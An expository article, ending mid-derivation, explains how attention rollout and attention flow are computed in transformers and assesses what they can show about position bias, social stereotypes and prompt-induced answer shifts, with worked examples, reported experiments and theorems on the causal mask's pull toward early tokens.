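# Attention rollout as an explanation of bias in transformers, and what attention-flow analysis cannot show

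## How attention moves information between tokens, and what explaining a bias would mean

Attention rollout estimates how much each part of a transformer's input reaches its output. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most large language models, passes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every word take in information from other words, in proportions that researchers can read as numbers between 0 and 1. Rollout multiplies these proportions through the whole stack. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) introduced it as a diagnostic tool for visualisation and debugging. It has since become the basis of a theory of position bias, the tendency of language models to favour words at certain places in a text, whatever the words are. Researchers also use attention measures to explain social stereotypes in a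 model's output and answers that shift toward an opinion the user has voiced.

Whether such explanations hold depends on what attention does inside a layer, and on what a researcher means by "explain".

### One token's path through a layer

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each word in the prompt "The nurse said that" is one token, the model computes a probability for every possible next token at the last position, which holds "that". *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps of this computation for the decoder-only transformer, the design used in GPT-style models.

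Each token starts as a vector, a long list of numbers that the model looks up in a table. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. Each block takes a normalised copy of the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back to the stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel between layers, since it does no processing of its own. What one block adds stays in the stream unless a later block cancels it by adding the negative.

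A layer has two blocks, and attention comes first. The attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel. For position $i$, a head computes a query vector from that position's residual stream $x_i$, and a key vector from the stream $x_j$ of each position $j$ that it may read. The dot product of query and key gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into attention weights:

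$$s_{i,j} = \frac{(x_i W_Q)(x_j W_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad a_{i,j} = \frac{e^{s_{i,j}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{i,k}}}$$

Here $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are matrices learned in training, and $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights are positive and sum to 1. If a head at "that" gives the four tokens of the prompt scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 1, and the attention weights are about 0.61 for "The", 0.22 for "nurse" and 0.08 for each of the other two.

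The sum runs only over $k \le i$ because of the causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The model sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, which softmax converts to a weight of zero. The mask alone makes positions unequal, because all four positions can attend to "The" but only the last can attend to "that".

With the weights in hand, the head forms its output:

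$$\text{head}(i) = \sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

The matrix $W_V$ turns each residual-stream vector into a value vector. The head averages the value vectors, weighted by attention, and the output projection $W_O$ converts the average back to the size of the residual stream. The block then sums the outputs of its heads and adds the total to $x_i$.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, also called the feed-forward network, then processes each position separately. It multiplies the updated vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each number in the result, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the outcome to the stream. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at "that" into one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

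Attention is therefore the only way information moves from one position to another. If an engineer blocked every head in every layer from reading the position of "nurse", that word could not affect what the model predicts after "that". This is a good reason to look at attention when asking which tokens matter. But as the head formula shows, a token does not necessarily matter in proportion to the attention it gets.

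### Where a head reads and what it writes

The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ enter the formula only through the attention weights, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ only through the content that the weights multiply. Elhage and colleagues call the first pair the QK circuit, which determines the positions a head reads from, and the second pair the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes after reading a position. They separate the two with a thought experiment in which they run a model twice. They record every attention weight on the first run and fix the weights at those values on the second, which leaves only the OV circuits at work. In a model built only of attention blocks, the logits on the second run are a linear function of the input tokens.

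If "engineer" replaces "nurse" in the prompt and the head gives it the same weight of 0.22, the OV circuit can still raise the logit of "she" for "nurse" and of "he" for "engineer". A researcher who compared only the attention weights would miss this difference. Conversely, "The" received the largest weight in the row, 0.61, but it contributes almost nothing if the OV circuit maps its vector to something close to zero.

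The separation between QK and OV circuits is cleanest in small models. Elhage and colleagues studied models with at most two layers and no MLP blocks, and reported much less success with models that had MLP blocks. Even in a two-layer model, a second-layer head computes its queries and keys from a residual stream that first-layer heads have written to, so the output of one OV circuit can change which tokens a later head attends to. In a model with dozens of layers, the QK and OV circuits still describe any single head exactly, but they do not divide the whole model into two independent halves.

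### Three things called bias

Position bias is a systematic preference for tokens at certain positions, regardless of their content. For example, a model judging two essays shows position bias if it prefers whichever comes first, even after they are swapped. A preference for early tokens is called primacy, and a preference for late tokens is called recency. Together they can produce the "lost-in-the-middle" effect, in which models make poor use of the middle of a long text. According to *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026), these preferences persist across tasks and even when the words are scrambled, which suggests they come from the architecture rather than the text's meaning.

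Social bias is a systematic difference in what a model associates with groups of people. A model has it if it continues "The nurse said that" with "she" and "The engineer said that" with "he", though neither sentence gives the person's gender. Abnar and Zuidema used a related set-up to study how a model resolves pronouns. They gave BERT, a model that fills in blanks, the sentence "The author talked to Sara about ___ book", compared the probabilities of "his" and "her", and measured the attention from the blank to "author" and to "Sara". With occupations in place of the names, the same comparison would measure a stereotype.

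Prompt-induced bias occurs when a cue in the prompt changes a model's answer but should not. For example, a model that would otherwise choose C on a multiple-choice question might choose B if the user adds "I think it's B". A persona or a hint about the user's background can also bias the answer.

The definition of position bias doesn't depend on what any token means, so a theory built from the causal mask and typical attention patterns has a fair chance of explaining it. Such a theory can't explain social bias, which depends on the meanings of words like "nurse" and "engineer" that occupy the same position in their sentences. With prompt-induced bias, the cue's position may affect how strongly it works. But "I think it's B" and "I think it's C" push the model toward different answers even though they have the same length and position, and a theory that considers only position has to predict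 the same effect for both.

### Four claims about attention, and how to check them

A researcher who reports an attention result for any of these biases may be making one of four claims, each of which needs different evidence.

The weakest claim is a description of attention, for example, that across a thousand prompts the last position gives most of its attention weight to the first token. Anyone with access to the model can verify this by reading off the weights. A rollout score is also a description of attention, because it is arithmetic on attention weights. Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, say that attention-based methods, including rollout, reveal internal routing but do not measure a token's actual influence on the final prediction.

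A prediction of token influence goes further. It holds that the tokens with high attention scores are also the ones that change the output most, usually as an average over many texts. To test it, a researcher needs a measure of influence that does not come from the attention weights, and two are common. Gradient influence asks how sharply the output responds to a tiny change in a token's embedding, the vector with which the token enters the model. Herasimchyk and colleagues compute it as

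$$g_j(x) = \left\lVert \nabla_{e_j} P(y \mid x) \right\rVert_2$$

where $e_j$ is the embedding of token $j$ and $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to its own top prediction $y$ on input $x$. They average the scores over a corpus and rescale them to sum to 1, which yields a profile of influence by position. Gradients are local, and they can saturate: if the model already gives "she" a probability of 0.999, small nudges to any embedding hardly move it, although deleting "nurse" might change the answer.

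Blank-out makes a large change to the input instead of a tiny one. The researcher removes one token at a time and records how much the output changes. Abnar and Zuidema replaced each token with an unknown-word placeholder and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. Herasimchyk and colleagues set the token's embedding to zero, left all positions and the causal mask unchanged, and measured the absolute change in the logit of the token the model originally predicted. Text with a missing token is unlike the text a model is trained on, and Ferrando and colleagues warn that the model's predictions on such inputs may be unrepresentative. Removing tokens one at a time also misses redundancy. If a prompt mentions the nurse twice, blanking either mention alone may change nothing, so both would score near zero.

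Attributing a single output means making a claim about one case, such as that the model wrote "she" in a particular sentence because of the word "nurse". An influence profile over a corpus cannot establish such a claim, since early tokens may carry the most influence on average while the second token decides this case. Herasimchyk and colleagues say that their target is systematic position bias and not input-specific attribution.

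An attribution should be judged by its faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects the computation that produced the output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to a person. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The highlights help people spot errors and make better decisions, but they have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. They therefore argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. The warning applies with some force to bias research, where a heat-map that highlights "nurse" will satisfy a reader who already suspects a stereotype. Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heat-map as a claim about which tokens mattered, which erasure can test,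 because removing the tokens marked as important should change the decision. They also argue for grading faithfulness by degree, for particular models, tasks or kinds of input. Every explanation simplifies, so some input will always expose a mismatch, and a pass-or-fail standard would reject every method.

The strongest claim is that a specific mechanism inside the model causes the bias, for example that certain heads carry information from "nurse" to the last position and thereby produce the pronoun. Researchers usually test such a claim with activation patching. They run the model on "The engineer said that" and save the output of one head, then run it on "The nurse said that" with the saved output in place of the head's own, and let the rest of the computation proceed. If the gap between the logits of "she" and "he" shrinks, the head's output had a causal effect on the pronoun. Patching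 only the attention weights tests where the head reads, while patching its whole output tests reading and writing together. The replacement can also be an average over many prompts, zeros or random noise, though Ferrando and colleagues caution that zeros and noise may push the model into states it never normally enters. They also note that other components sometimes compensate for a patched one, so a small effect does not prove that the head normally contributes nothing.

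Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, give a general rule for matching claims to evidence, using Judea Pearl's causal ladder. The ladder runs from association (do A and B go together?) through intervention (does changing A change B?) to counterfactuals (for this very input, would changing A have changed B?). Evidence from one rung is not enough to support a claim on a higher one. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests. If a researcher can predict refusals from a layer's activations, refusal is decodable there, but the layer may not compute it. If editing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the edit has an effect under the conditions tested, but the researcher may not have found *the* refusal mechanism.

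The rule sorts the four claims reasonably well, although they do not match the rungs one to one. A researcher who finds that a rollout profile resembles a blank-out profile has intervened on the input tokens but not on the attention weights, so the link between attention and influence remains an association. Attribution of a single output is a counterfactual claim, and Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims about a model's internals as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Counterfactual claims about input tokens are easier to check, because anyone can rerun the prompt with one word changed, but the answer may depend on whether "nurse" is replaced with a blank or with "engineer". A claim about mechanism requires interventions inside the model.

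In its original form, rollout uses only attention weights and a fixed allowance for the residual stream, so it starts as a description. Any stronger claim must rest on assumptions about how attention weights combine across layers, or on agreement with measurements made independently of those weights. The question is which of the four claims rollout can support on this basis, and for which of the three kinds of bias.

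## How attention rollout and attention flow are computed

In the first layer, an attention weight refers to a single token. From the second layer on, it refers to a position whose vector already mixes information from other tokens. If a second-layer head at "that" gives the position of "nurse" a weight of 0.22, the vector at that position already contains information from "The". The mixing increases with depth. In the small transformer that Abnar and Zuidema trained, the raw attention weights above the third layer were almost uniform and had no interpretable pattern. They proposed two ways of tracing the weights back to the input tokens, attention rollout and attention flow.

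Both methods work on a graph with one node for each position in each layer. Edges run from each node to the nodes it attends to in the layer below, and each edge is labeled with its attention weight. The two methods prepare these weights the same way but combine them differently.

### Preparing the weights

Each attention head in a layer has a square matrix of weights, in which row $i$ holds the weights that position $i$ gives to all positions. The first step is to average the matrices of all heads in each layer into one. Averaging loses information. If a layer has two heads, and one gives all its weight to "The" while the other gives all its weight to "nurse", the average gives each token 0.5. To study one head, Abnar and Zuidema keep that head's own matrix at the layer of interest and merge the heads only in the layers below, because the model mixes the outputs of its heads before passing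 them to the next layer.

The second step allows for the residual stream, in which each position keeps its old content as well as receiving new content. Abnar and Zuidema write $V_\ell$ for the vectors at all positions in layer $\ell$ and $A$ for the averaged attention matrix, and describe the update as

$$V_{\ell+1} = V_\ell + A V_\ell = (A + I)\,V_\ell$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every position as it was. The rows of $A + I$ sum to 2, so they halve it to get

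$$\hat{A} = 0.5\,A + 0.5\,I$$

The update equation contains neither $W_V$ nor $W_O$, so it treats every head as if it copied vectors between positions unchanged. The halving also fixes the mixing weight λ at 0.5 in every layer, regardless of the size of the attention block's output. Herasimchyk and colleagues later dropped this assumption.

Suppose that a text has three tokens and a model has two layers and a causal mask, and that every position divides its attention evenly among the positions it may read. Both layers then have the same matrices:

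$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1/2 & 1/2 & 0 \\ 1/3 & 1/3 & 1/3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat{A} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1/4 & 3/4 & 0 \\ 1/6 & 1/6 & 2/3 \end{pmatrix}$$

Chowdhury (2026) points out in *Lost in the Middle at Birth* that uniform attention is the expected pattern in a decoder before training. At that point, queries and keys are random, so their expected dot product is about zero, and softmax gives each of the $i$ available positions a weight of about $1/i$.

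### Rollout: multiply along each path, then add the paths

Abnar and Zuidema read each weight as the proportion of information that passes along an edge. A path from an output position down to an input token crosses one edge per layer, and the product of its weights is the proportion that arrives by that path. Several paths usually lead to the same token, so the token's score is the sum of their products. Matrix multiplication does both operations at once, and the rollout of a model with $L$ layers is

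$$R = \hat{A}^{(L)}\,\hat{A}^{(L-1)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(1)}$$

The entry $R_{ij}$ is the share of position $i$ that rollout assigns to input token $j$. According to the survey *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023), this product relies on the assumption that the identities of the input tokens combine linearly from layer to layer, in proportion to the attention weights.

The example first uses the attention matrix $A$ without the residual. Three paths connect the last position to the first token. They pass through the first, second and third positions of the middle layer and have weights $1/3 \times 1$, $1/3 \times 1/2$ and $1/3 \times 1/3$, which sum to 11/18. Two paths lead to the second token, with a total weight of 5/18, and one leads to the third, with a weight of 2/18.

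The three tokens have equal scores after one layer, but after two the first token's score is more than five times the last token's. The tokens in this example have no content, and every head weights the positions it can attend to equally. The early tokens score higher only because the causal mask leaves more paths to them. So higher rollout scores near the start of a prompt are not, by themselves, evidence that the model has learned to give opening words more weight.

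With the residual included, the last position's scores are 23/72, 17/72 and 32/72, or about 0.32, 0.24 and 0.44. Now the last token leads and the middle one trails. Squaring $\hat{A}$ term by term shows why:

$$\hat{A}^2 = \tfrac{1}{4} I + \tfrac{1}{2} A + \tfrac{1}{4} A^2$$

A quarter of the total weight skips attention in both layers and stays with the last token. Half passes through attention once and spreads evenly over the three tokens. Only the remaining quarter, which passes through attention twice, favors the earlier tokens. Chowdhury's formula for any number of tokens and layers under even attention gives the same fractions for this case. The fractions change with more layers. Herasimchyk and colleagues cite a proof by Wu and colleagues that, without the residual, all the weight ends up on the first token as the number of layers grows without limit.

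Some features of a rollout map come from multiplying the attention matrices, regardless of what the model has learned. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, treat rollout as a product of row-stochastic matrices, which have no negative entries and whose rows each sum to 1. When such matrices are multiplied, their rows often become more alike. The Dobrushin coefficient measures how different the rows still are, as half the largest total difference between any two of them. It equals 1 if two rows give weight to entirely different tokens and 0 if all rows are identical. In the three-token example, it falls from 0.83 after one layer to 0.68 after two. Once the coefficient is small, rollout gives almost the same scores for every output position. Biccari and colleagues observed this convergence with depth in transformers they trained to predict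 people's age from metabolic measurements, and they warn that it is not evidence of learning or of relevance to the task. They use rollout to diagnose how attention spreads and do not call it a causal explanation.

The formula also has no term for the word the model predicts. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), which applies the same formula to image classifiers, notes that the scores are the same whichever class the model ranks highest. For "The nurse said that", rollout gives a single profile at "that", and a researcher would have to use it to explain both "she" and "he". Rollout therefore cannot represent the gap between the logits for these two words, which researchers studying gender bias want to explain.

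### Flow: treat each weight as the width of a pipe

Attention flow uses the same graph but treats each weight as a capacity, the most that an edge can carry. A flow assigns an amount to every edge so that no edge exceeds its capacity and the amount entering each intermediate node equals the amount leaving it. An input token's score is the largest possible flow from the output position to that token. Abnar and Zuidema compute it separately for each token with a standard maximum-flow algorithm.

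In the example with the residual, the last position has pipes of width 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3 to the three positions in the middle layer. Each route to the first token can carry as much as its narrowest pipe:

- through the first middle position, the smaller of 1/6 and 1, which is 1/6
- through the second, the smaller of 1/6 and 1/4, which is 1/6
- through the third, the smaller of 2/3 and 1/6, which is 1/6

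The first token's score is therefore 1/2. By the same reasoning, the second token gets 1/3 and the third gets 2/3. These scores add up to 3/2, so the researcher has to rescale them before treating them as shares.

| Scores from the last position | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout without residual | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Rollout with residual | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Flow with residual | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
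| Flow with residual, rescaled to sum to 1 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.44 |

In a two-layer model, no two routes to a token share a connection, so their capacities can be added. In a deeper model, many routes share a connection, and adding their capacities could count more flow than that connection can carry. Computing attention flow therefore requires an algorithm that considers the whole network.

The two methods also diverge with depth. A path with a weight of 0.5 in each of six layers contributes 0.5⁶, or about 0.016, to rollout. The same path can carry a flow of 0.5, because each edge on it has a capacity of 0.5. Unlike flow, rollout therefore penalises long chains of moderate weights. Abnar and Zuidema describe flow as the maximum possibility that a token's identity reaches the higher layers, and rollout as the stricter measure. In their heat-maps, rollout picked out a few tokens sharply, while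 flow spread its scores over a larger set.

They give the running time of rollout as $O(d \cdot n^2)$ and that of flow as $O(d^2 \cdot n^4)$, for $d$ layers and $n$ tokens. For 24 layers and 1,000 tokens, the first expression comes to 24 million and the second to 576 trillion. The rollout figure applies to a single output position, and scoring every position requires full matrix products, which take longer. Flow is still practical on short texts. In *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022) report that analysing GPT-2 as it completed the sentence "My name is John, my profession is" took between 1.4 and 2.1 seconds on a personal computer. For longer texts they suggest merging layers or grouping tokens, which makes the result more approximate.

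### The original tests

Abnar and Zuidema tested both measures on a task where a person can tell which word should matter. They trained a transformer with six layers and eight heads per layer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence would be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the verb should be singular because it agrees with "key", not "cabinets". The model was an encoder, so it had no causal mask, and it made its prediction at a special classification token, with 96% accuracy.

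For 2,000 sentences, "Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers" ranks the input tokens by attention from the classification token and compares this ranking with the rankings by blank-out and by gradients. The comparison uses Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated.

| Measure | Correlation with blank-out | Correlation with gradients |
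|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, first layer | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Raw attention, final layer | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Rollout, final layer | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Flow, final layer | 0.70 | 0.61 |

Both methods did much better than raw attention in the final layer. But raw attention in the first layer, where each position still holds a single token, came within 0.02 of rollout on both comparisons. Results also varied between sentences, with a spread of about 0.24 around rollout's average of 0.71. Rollout did recover information that the upper layers had obscured, but on this task first-layer attention gave nearly as much of it without the need to multiply attention matrices across layers.

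The advantage almost disappeared on a larger model. Abnar and Zuidema compared the rankings with gradients on 100 sentences, using DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, trained for sentiment classification. The final-layer correlations were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. With a spread of about 0.2, none of the three is much help in predicting which words the gradients rank highly.

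The individual sentences that Abnar and Zuidema examined are harder to interpret. When the small model correctly classified a sentence about an "article" on large "systems", both methods gave high scores to the subject and to the distracting noun. When it misclassified another sentence, both gave a high score to a plural noun that was not the subject. Abnar and Zuidema suggest that this can explain the mistake, but a wrong noun also scored high in the sentence that the model classified correctly. Their pronoun tests with BERT were mixed too. For "The author talked to Sara about ___ book", rollout and flow both matched the pronoun to which BERT gave the higher probability, but for "Mary convinced John of ___ love" only flow did.

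Rollout did less well in a later comparison. In *Generalized Attention Flow*, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) ranked the tokens in five text-classification datasets by various methods, masked the top 10% to 90% of them, and measured how far the probability of the predicted label fell. A better ranking should produce a larger fall. Rollout did worse than raw attention on four of the five datasets. On Yelp reviews, the average fall was 0.26 for rollout and 0.38 for raw attention. The paper's version of attention flow beat raw attention on four of the five, mostly by small margins. The evidence that rollout predicts token influence in general is therefore weak, and its success where it does work probably depends on the particular model and task.

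### Attention flow as a Shapley value

Attention flow seemed to gain a firmer foundation when Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, linked it to game theory. The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the input tokens, and a function $v(S)$ gives the payoff that any subset $S$ of them would earn. To find the value of player $i$, one imagines the players joining in every possible order and averages how much the payoff rises when $i$ joins:

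$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \left[ v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi}) \right]$$

where $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of players who join before $i$ in the order $\pi$. The rule gives nothing to a player who never changes the payoff, treats interchangeable players alike, and adds up consistently when two games are combined. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky regard these properties as axioms of faithful interpretation.

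Their proof defines the payoff of a set of tokens as the flow that passes through them when the maximum-flow algorithm is run once on the whole graph. They argue that, because tokens in the same layer have no edges between them, blocking one token removes its own flow and leaves the flow through the others unchanged. Each token then adds the same amount whenever it joins the set, so its Shapley value, which is the average of those amounts, equals its flow. They also prove that raw attention weights cannot be Shapley values, except in a degenerate case, and say that a simple extension of the proof rules out rollout.

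Metzger and colleagues reject a step in this argument because two tokens in the same layer can share limited capacity later in the network, even without an edge between them. Suppose a later node gives each of two tokens a weight of 0.5, and the rest of the network gives that node only 0.5. At most 0.5 can then flow through the node, whether from one token or both, so adding the second token does not increase the flow.

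Azarkhalili and Libbrecht raise a different problem, which is that a network often has several maximum flows. In the three-token example, the pipes that leave the last position have a total width of 1. A maximum flow can deliver that total to the three tokens as 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, or as 1/2, 0 and 1/2. The definition doesn't specify which flow to use, although the first token's score is three times as high in the second.

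Both groups propose a fix that defines the payoff of a set of tokens as the sum of its members' flows. Metzger and colleagues return to computing a separate maximum flow for each token. Each flow is then a Shapley value by construction, a result they call trivial. In the example, the three tokens would share a payoff of 3/2, although the last position can pass on only 1. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht add a penalty, called a log barrier, that rises steeply as a pipe comes close to empty or full, so there is exactly one best solution.

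In every version, the fairness properties guarantee a fair division of flow among the tokens, but flow is a different quantity from the model's output and need not track the prediction. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge part of this limit when they say that total flow reflects the model's confidence but not whether its prediction is correct. Even the link to confidence fails when all the flow starts at one output position. The weights in each row sum to 1, so exactly 1 unit can leave that position and reach the input, however confident the model is.

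An experiment by Metzger and colleagues shows that a token can change a model's answer while having little attention flow. They gave a RoBERTa-based sentiment classifier the sentence "John is a good killer", which it labelled negative with a probability of 0.89. When they added a smiling emoji, the most likely label became positive, at 0.59. The word "killer" still had the highest attention flow of any ordinary token, and the emoji had little. Some individual heads sent all their flow to the emoji, but averaging over heads hid this.

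### What the causal mask does to both measures

Abnar and Zuidema ran all their tests on encoders. They warn that a decoder's causal mask skews attention toward the start of the text, and that attention rollout and attention flow will both show the same bias. They say the scores need to be normalised by the receptive field of attention (the positions each token can reach) before either measure is applied to a decoder, but they do not give a formula.

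Metzger and colleagues propose that attention flow should give every token the same score when every edge has the same capacity. In the three-token network, equal capacities would give the first token three units of flow, the second two and the third one, because that is how many routes each has. Dividing the scores by 3, 2 and 1 therefore satisfies the criterion. This turns the flows of 1/2, 1/3 and 2/3 into 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, and the first token's lead over the second disappears because it came entirely from the number of routes.

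Metzger and colleagues' printed divisor for the general case does not seem to achieve this. For a flow from token $m$ to position $n$ in a text of $O$ tokens, it is $1 + (O - (n - m)) - m$, which simplifies to $1 + O - n$ and so does not depend on $m$. Dividing the scores of all input tokens by the same number cannot correct the differences between them. This matters for their finding that the first token contributes most to the flow in GPT-2 and in DialoGPT, a chat model, whatever the text. They suggest that DialoGPT may have learned this pattern from short Reddit conversations. If their software uses the printed divisor, some of the effect may come from the mask alone.

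Normalising the rollout matrix removes the effect of the mask, which would otherwise favour the opening words of any text. Researchers should do this to find out which words in a prompt mattered, but not to explain position bias, because the mask may be one of the causes. Herasimchyk and colleagues therefore use the last row of the matrix without normalising it, and treat its bias toward certain positions as a prediction about the model.

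## Why rollout predicts a pull toward early tokens

In the two-layer example, uniform attention under a causal mask gave the first of three tokens a rollout score of 0.61 and the last token only 0.11. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that with enough layers the first token ends up with the entire score, regardless of the text's content. This theorem made rollout a theory of position bias as well as a way to draw heat-maps. Later work has mostly examined why real models behave less extremely, and the main proposed reason is the residual stream.

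### A random walk that ends at the first token

Wu and colleagues study a stack of attention layers with one head each and a causal mask. Their model has no residual stream, no MLP blocks and no normalisation. If $A^{(t)}$ is the attention matrix of layer $t$, counting from 0, then the vector at position $i$ after layer $t$ is

$$X_i^{(t+1)} = \sum_{j} \left(A^{(t)} \cdots A^{(0)}\right)_{ij} \, X_j^{(0)} \, W_V^{(0)} \cdots W_V^{(t)}$$

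The product of attention matrices is rollout without the residual. In this model, the assumption that token identities combine linearly is true. Every position holds a weighted average of the input vectors, all transformed by the same value matrices, and rollout gives the weights. Wu and colleagues write each weight as the probability $P^{(t)}(z_i = j)$ that position $i$ takes its context from token $j$.

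Their Theorem 4.1 states that for every position $i$ this probability tends to 1 for the first token as the number of layers grows. For every later token it shrinks exponentially:

$$P^{(t)}(z_i = j) \le C\,\bigl(1 - (j-1)\,\varepsilon\bigr)^t \qquad \text{for } 1 < j \le i$$

where $C$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants between 0 and 1. The theorem needs two assumptions. The query and key matrices must stay below some fixed size in all layers, and so must the running product of the value matrices.

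The published proof uses induction, but the argument is easier to follow as a random walk. The walk starts at the last position in the top layer and moves down one layer at a time. At each layer it picks its next position with probabilities equal to the attention weights, and the rollout score of token $j$ is the probability that the walk finishes at $j$. Because of the causal mask, the walk can only stay where it is or move to an earlier position. The first token can attend only to itself, so a walk that reaches it cannot leave, which makes it an absorbing state.

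The walk eventually reaches the first token because softmax gives every permitted position a positive weight. The two assumptions keep the softmax inputs bounded, so each of these weights is at least some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. To finish at token $j$, the walk has to avoid all $j-1$ earlier positions in every layer, because it can never move back to a later token. The chance of avoiding them is at most $1 - (j-1)\varepsilon$ per layer, and multiplying across layers gives the exponential bound. In the three-token example, the first token's rollout score reaches 0.998 after ten layers.

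The theorem depends on the fixed minimum $\varepsilon$, and so on the assumption that attention scores stay bounded at any depth. Positive weights alone would not be enough. Herasimchyk and colleagues give a counterexample with two tokens, in which the second token gives the first a weight of 1/4 in one layer, 1/8 in the next, and half the previous weight in each layer after that. Every weight is positive, but the second token's rollout score for itself never falls below about 0.58, however many layers are added.

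Taken literally, the theorem implies that the last position's vector depends only on the first token. Such a language model would be useless, because it would make the same prediction after "The nurse said that" and "The engineer said that", which both begin with "The". Herasimchyk and colleagues note that deep pretrained models do not collapse in this way, and that Wu and colleagues themselves identified the mismatch as an open problem.

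### Windows, prefixes and positional encodings

The argument extends to other masks, such as a sliding-window mask, under which each token attends only to itself and the $w-1$ tokens before it. In a text of $N$ tokens, the walk then needs at least $(N-1)/(w-1)$ layers to get from the last token to the first, which is ten layers for 1,001 tokens and a window of 101. Wu and colleagues prove that the walk still ends at the first token of the whole text, but more slowly, so a narrow window weakens the pull toward early tokens without eliminating it as layers are added.

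Under a prefix mask, the first $K$ tokens can all attend to one another. The walk becomes trapped among these tokens but keeps moving between them, so together they receive the entire score, and each one's share stays above some positive minimum. Wu and colleagues also found attention sinks on all the prefix tokens in small networks they trained under this mask, but only on the first token under the ordinary causal mask.

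Positional encodings, which tell a model where tokens are or how far apart they are, can work against the mask. One type, used in ALiBi models, subtracts a penalty of $m$ from the attention score for every token of distance. In a single layer, the attention weight then falls roughly as $e^{-mx}$ with distance $x$. Over several layers, every route back to a token $x$ positions earlier covers the same total distance and so pays the same total penalty. But there are more routes to distant tokens. Wu and colleagues show that after layers 0 to $t$ the score is, up to constant factors,

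$$\binom{t+x}{x}\, e^{-mx}$$

The binomial coefficient counts the routes. For two layers and a distance of two tokens it equals 3, which matches the three paths in the earlier example. The expression peaks at a distance of about

$$x^* = \frac{t}{e^m - 1}$$

The random walk explains this formula. If only distance affects attention and the start of the text is far away, the walk steps back by an average of $1/(e^m - 1)$ tokens per layer. For $m = 0.1$ the average step is about 9.5 tokens, which puts the peak about 295 tokens before the end in a 32-layer model. For $m = 0.8$ the peak is only 25 tokens back. If the text is too short to contain the peak, the expression is highest at the first token. These figures are rough, because the unknown constants multiply from layer to layer and can move the real peak when the content of the text also affects attention. For a text of fixed length, the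 penalty only delays the collapse, since every permitted weight still has a positive minimum.

RoPE, a more common encoding, rotates the query and key vectors by an angle proportional to their positions, so the score depends on the distance between them. Wu and colleagues focus on the dimensions that rotate most slowly, by about 1/10,000 of a radian per token, and assume that the query and key point in nearly the same direction before rotation. The attention weight then falls roughly as $e^{-c\,x^2\theta^2}$, where $x$ is the distance in tokens, $\theta$ is the angle per token and $c$ is a constant. With $c = 1$, a token 1,000 positions back loses only 1% of its weight, so this part of RoPE does little to counter the mask's pull toward early tokens.

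Wu and colleagues tested the effect of depth by training attention-only networks to read eight labelled items and return the label of the one that matched a query. They then tested the networks with the same item at two positions and measured how much accuracy changed when they switched which position's label counted as correct. Although the training data favoured no position, deeper networks were more biased toward the earlier position under every encoding. The ALiBi-style penalty counteracted this bias more than RoPE did.

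In a second experiment, two-layer networks with positional encodings did worst on middle items when the correct item in training was always the first or the last. This lost-in-the-middle effect did not appear when the training data was unbiased or favoured only one position. In these small networks, the effect therefore depended on the training data as well as the architecture.

### Adding the residual stream

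Herasimchyk and colleagues put the residual stream back with a mixing weight that can differ from layer to layer:

$$R^{(t)} = (1 - \lambda_t)\, I + \lambda_t\, A^{(t)}$$

At each layer, the random walk now follows attention with probability $\lambda_t$ and otherwise stays where it is. Setting every $\lambda_t$ to 1 gives Wu and colleagues' model, and setting them all to 1/2 gives Abnar and Zuidema's rollout.

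Herasimchyk and colleagues measure $\lambda_t$ from the vectors inside the model. If $X$ is the residual stream before the attention block and $a$ is what the block adds, then

$$\lambda = \frac{\lVert X + a \rVert + \lVert a \rVert - \lVert X \rVert}{2\,\lVert X + a \rVert}$$

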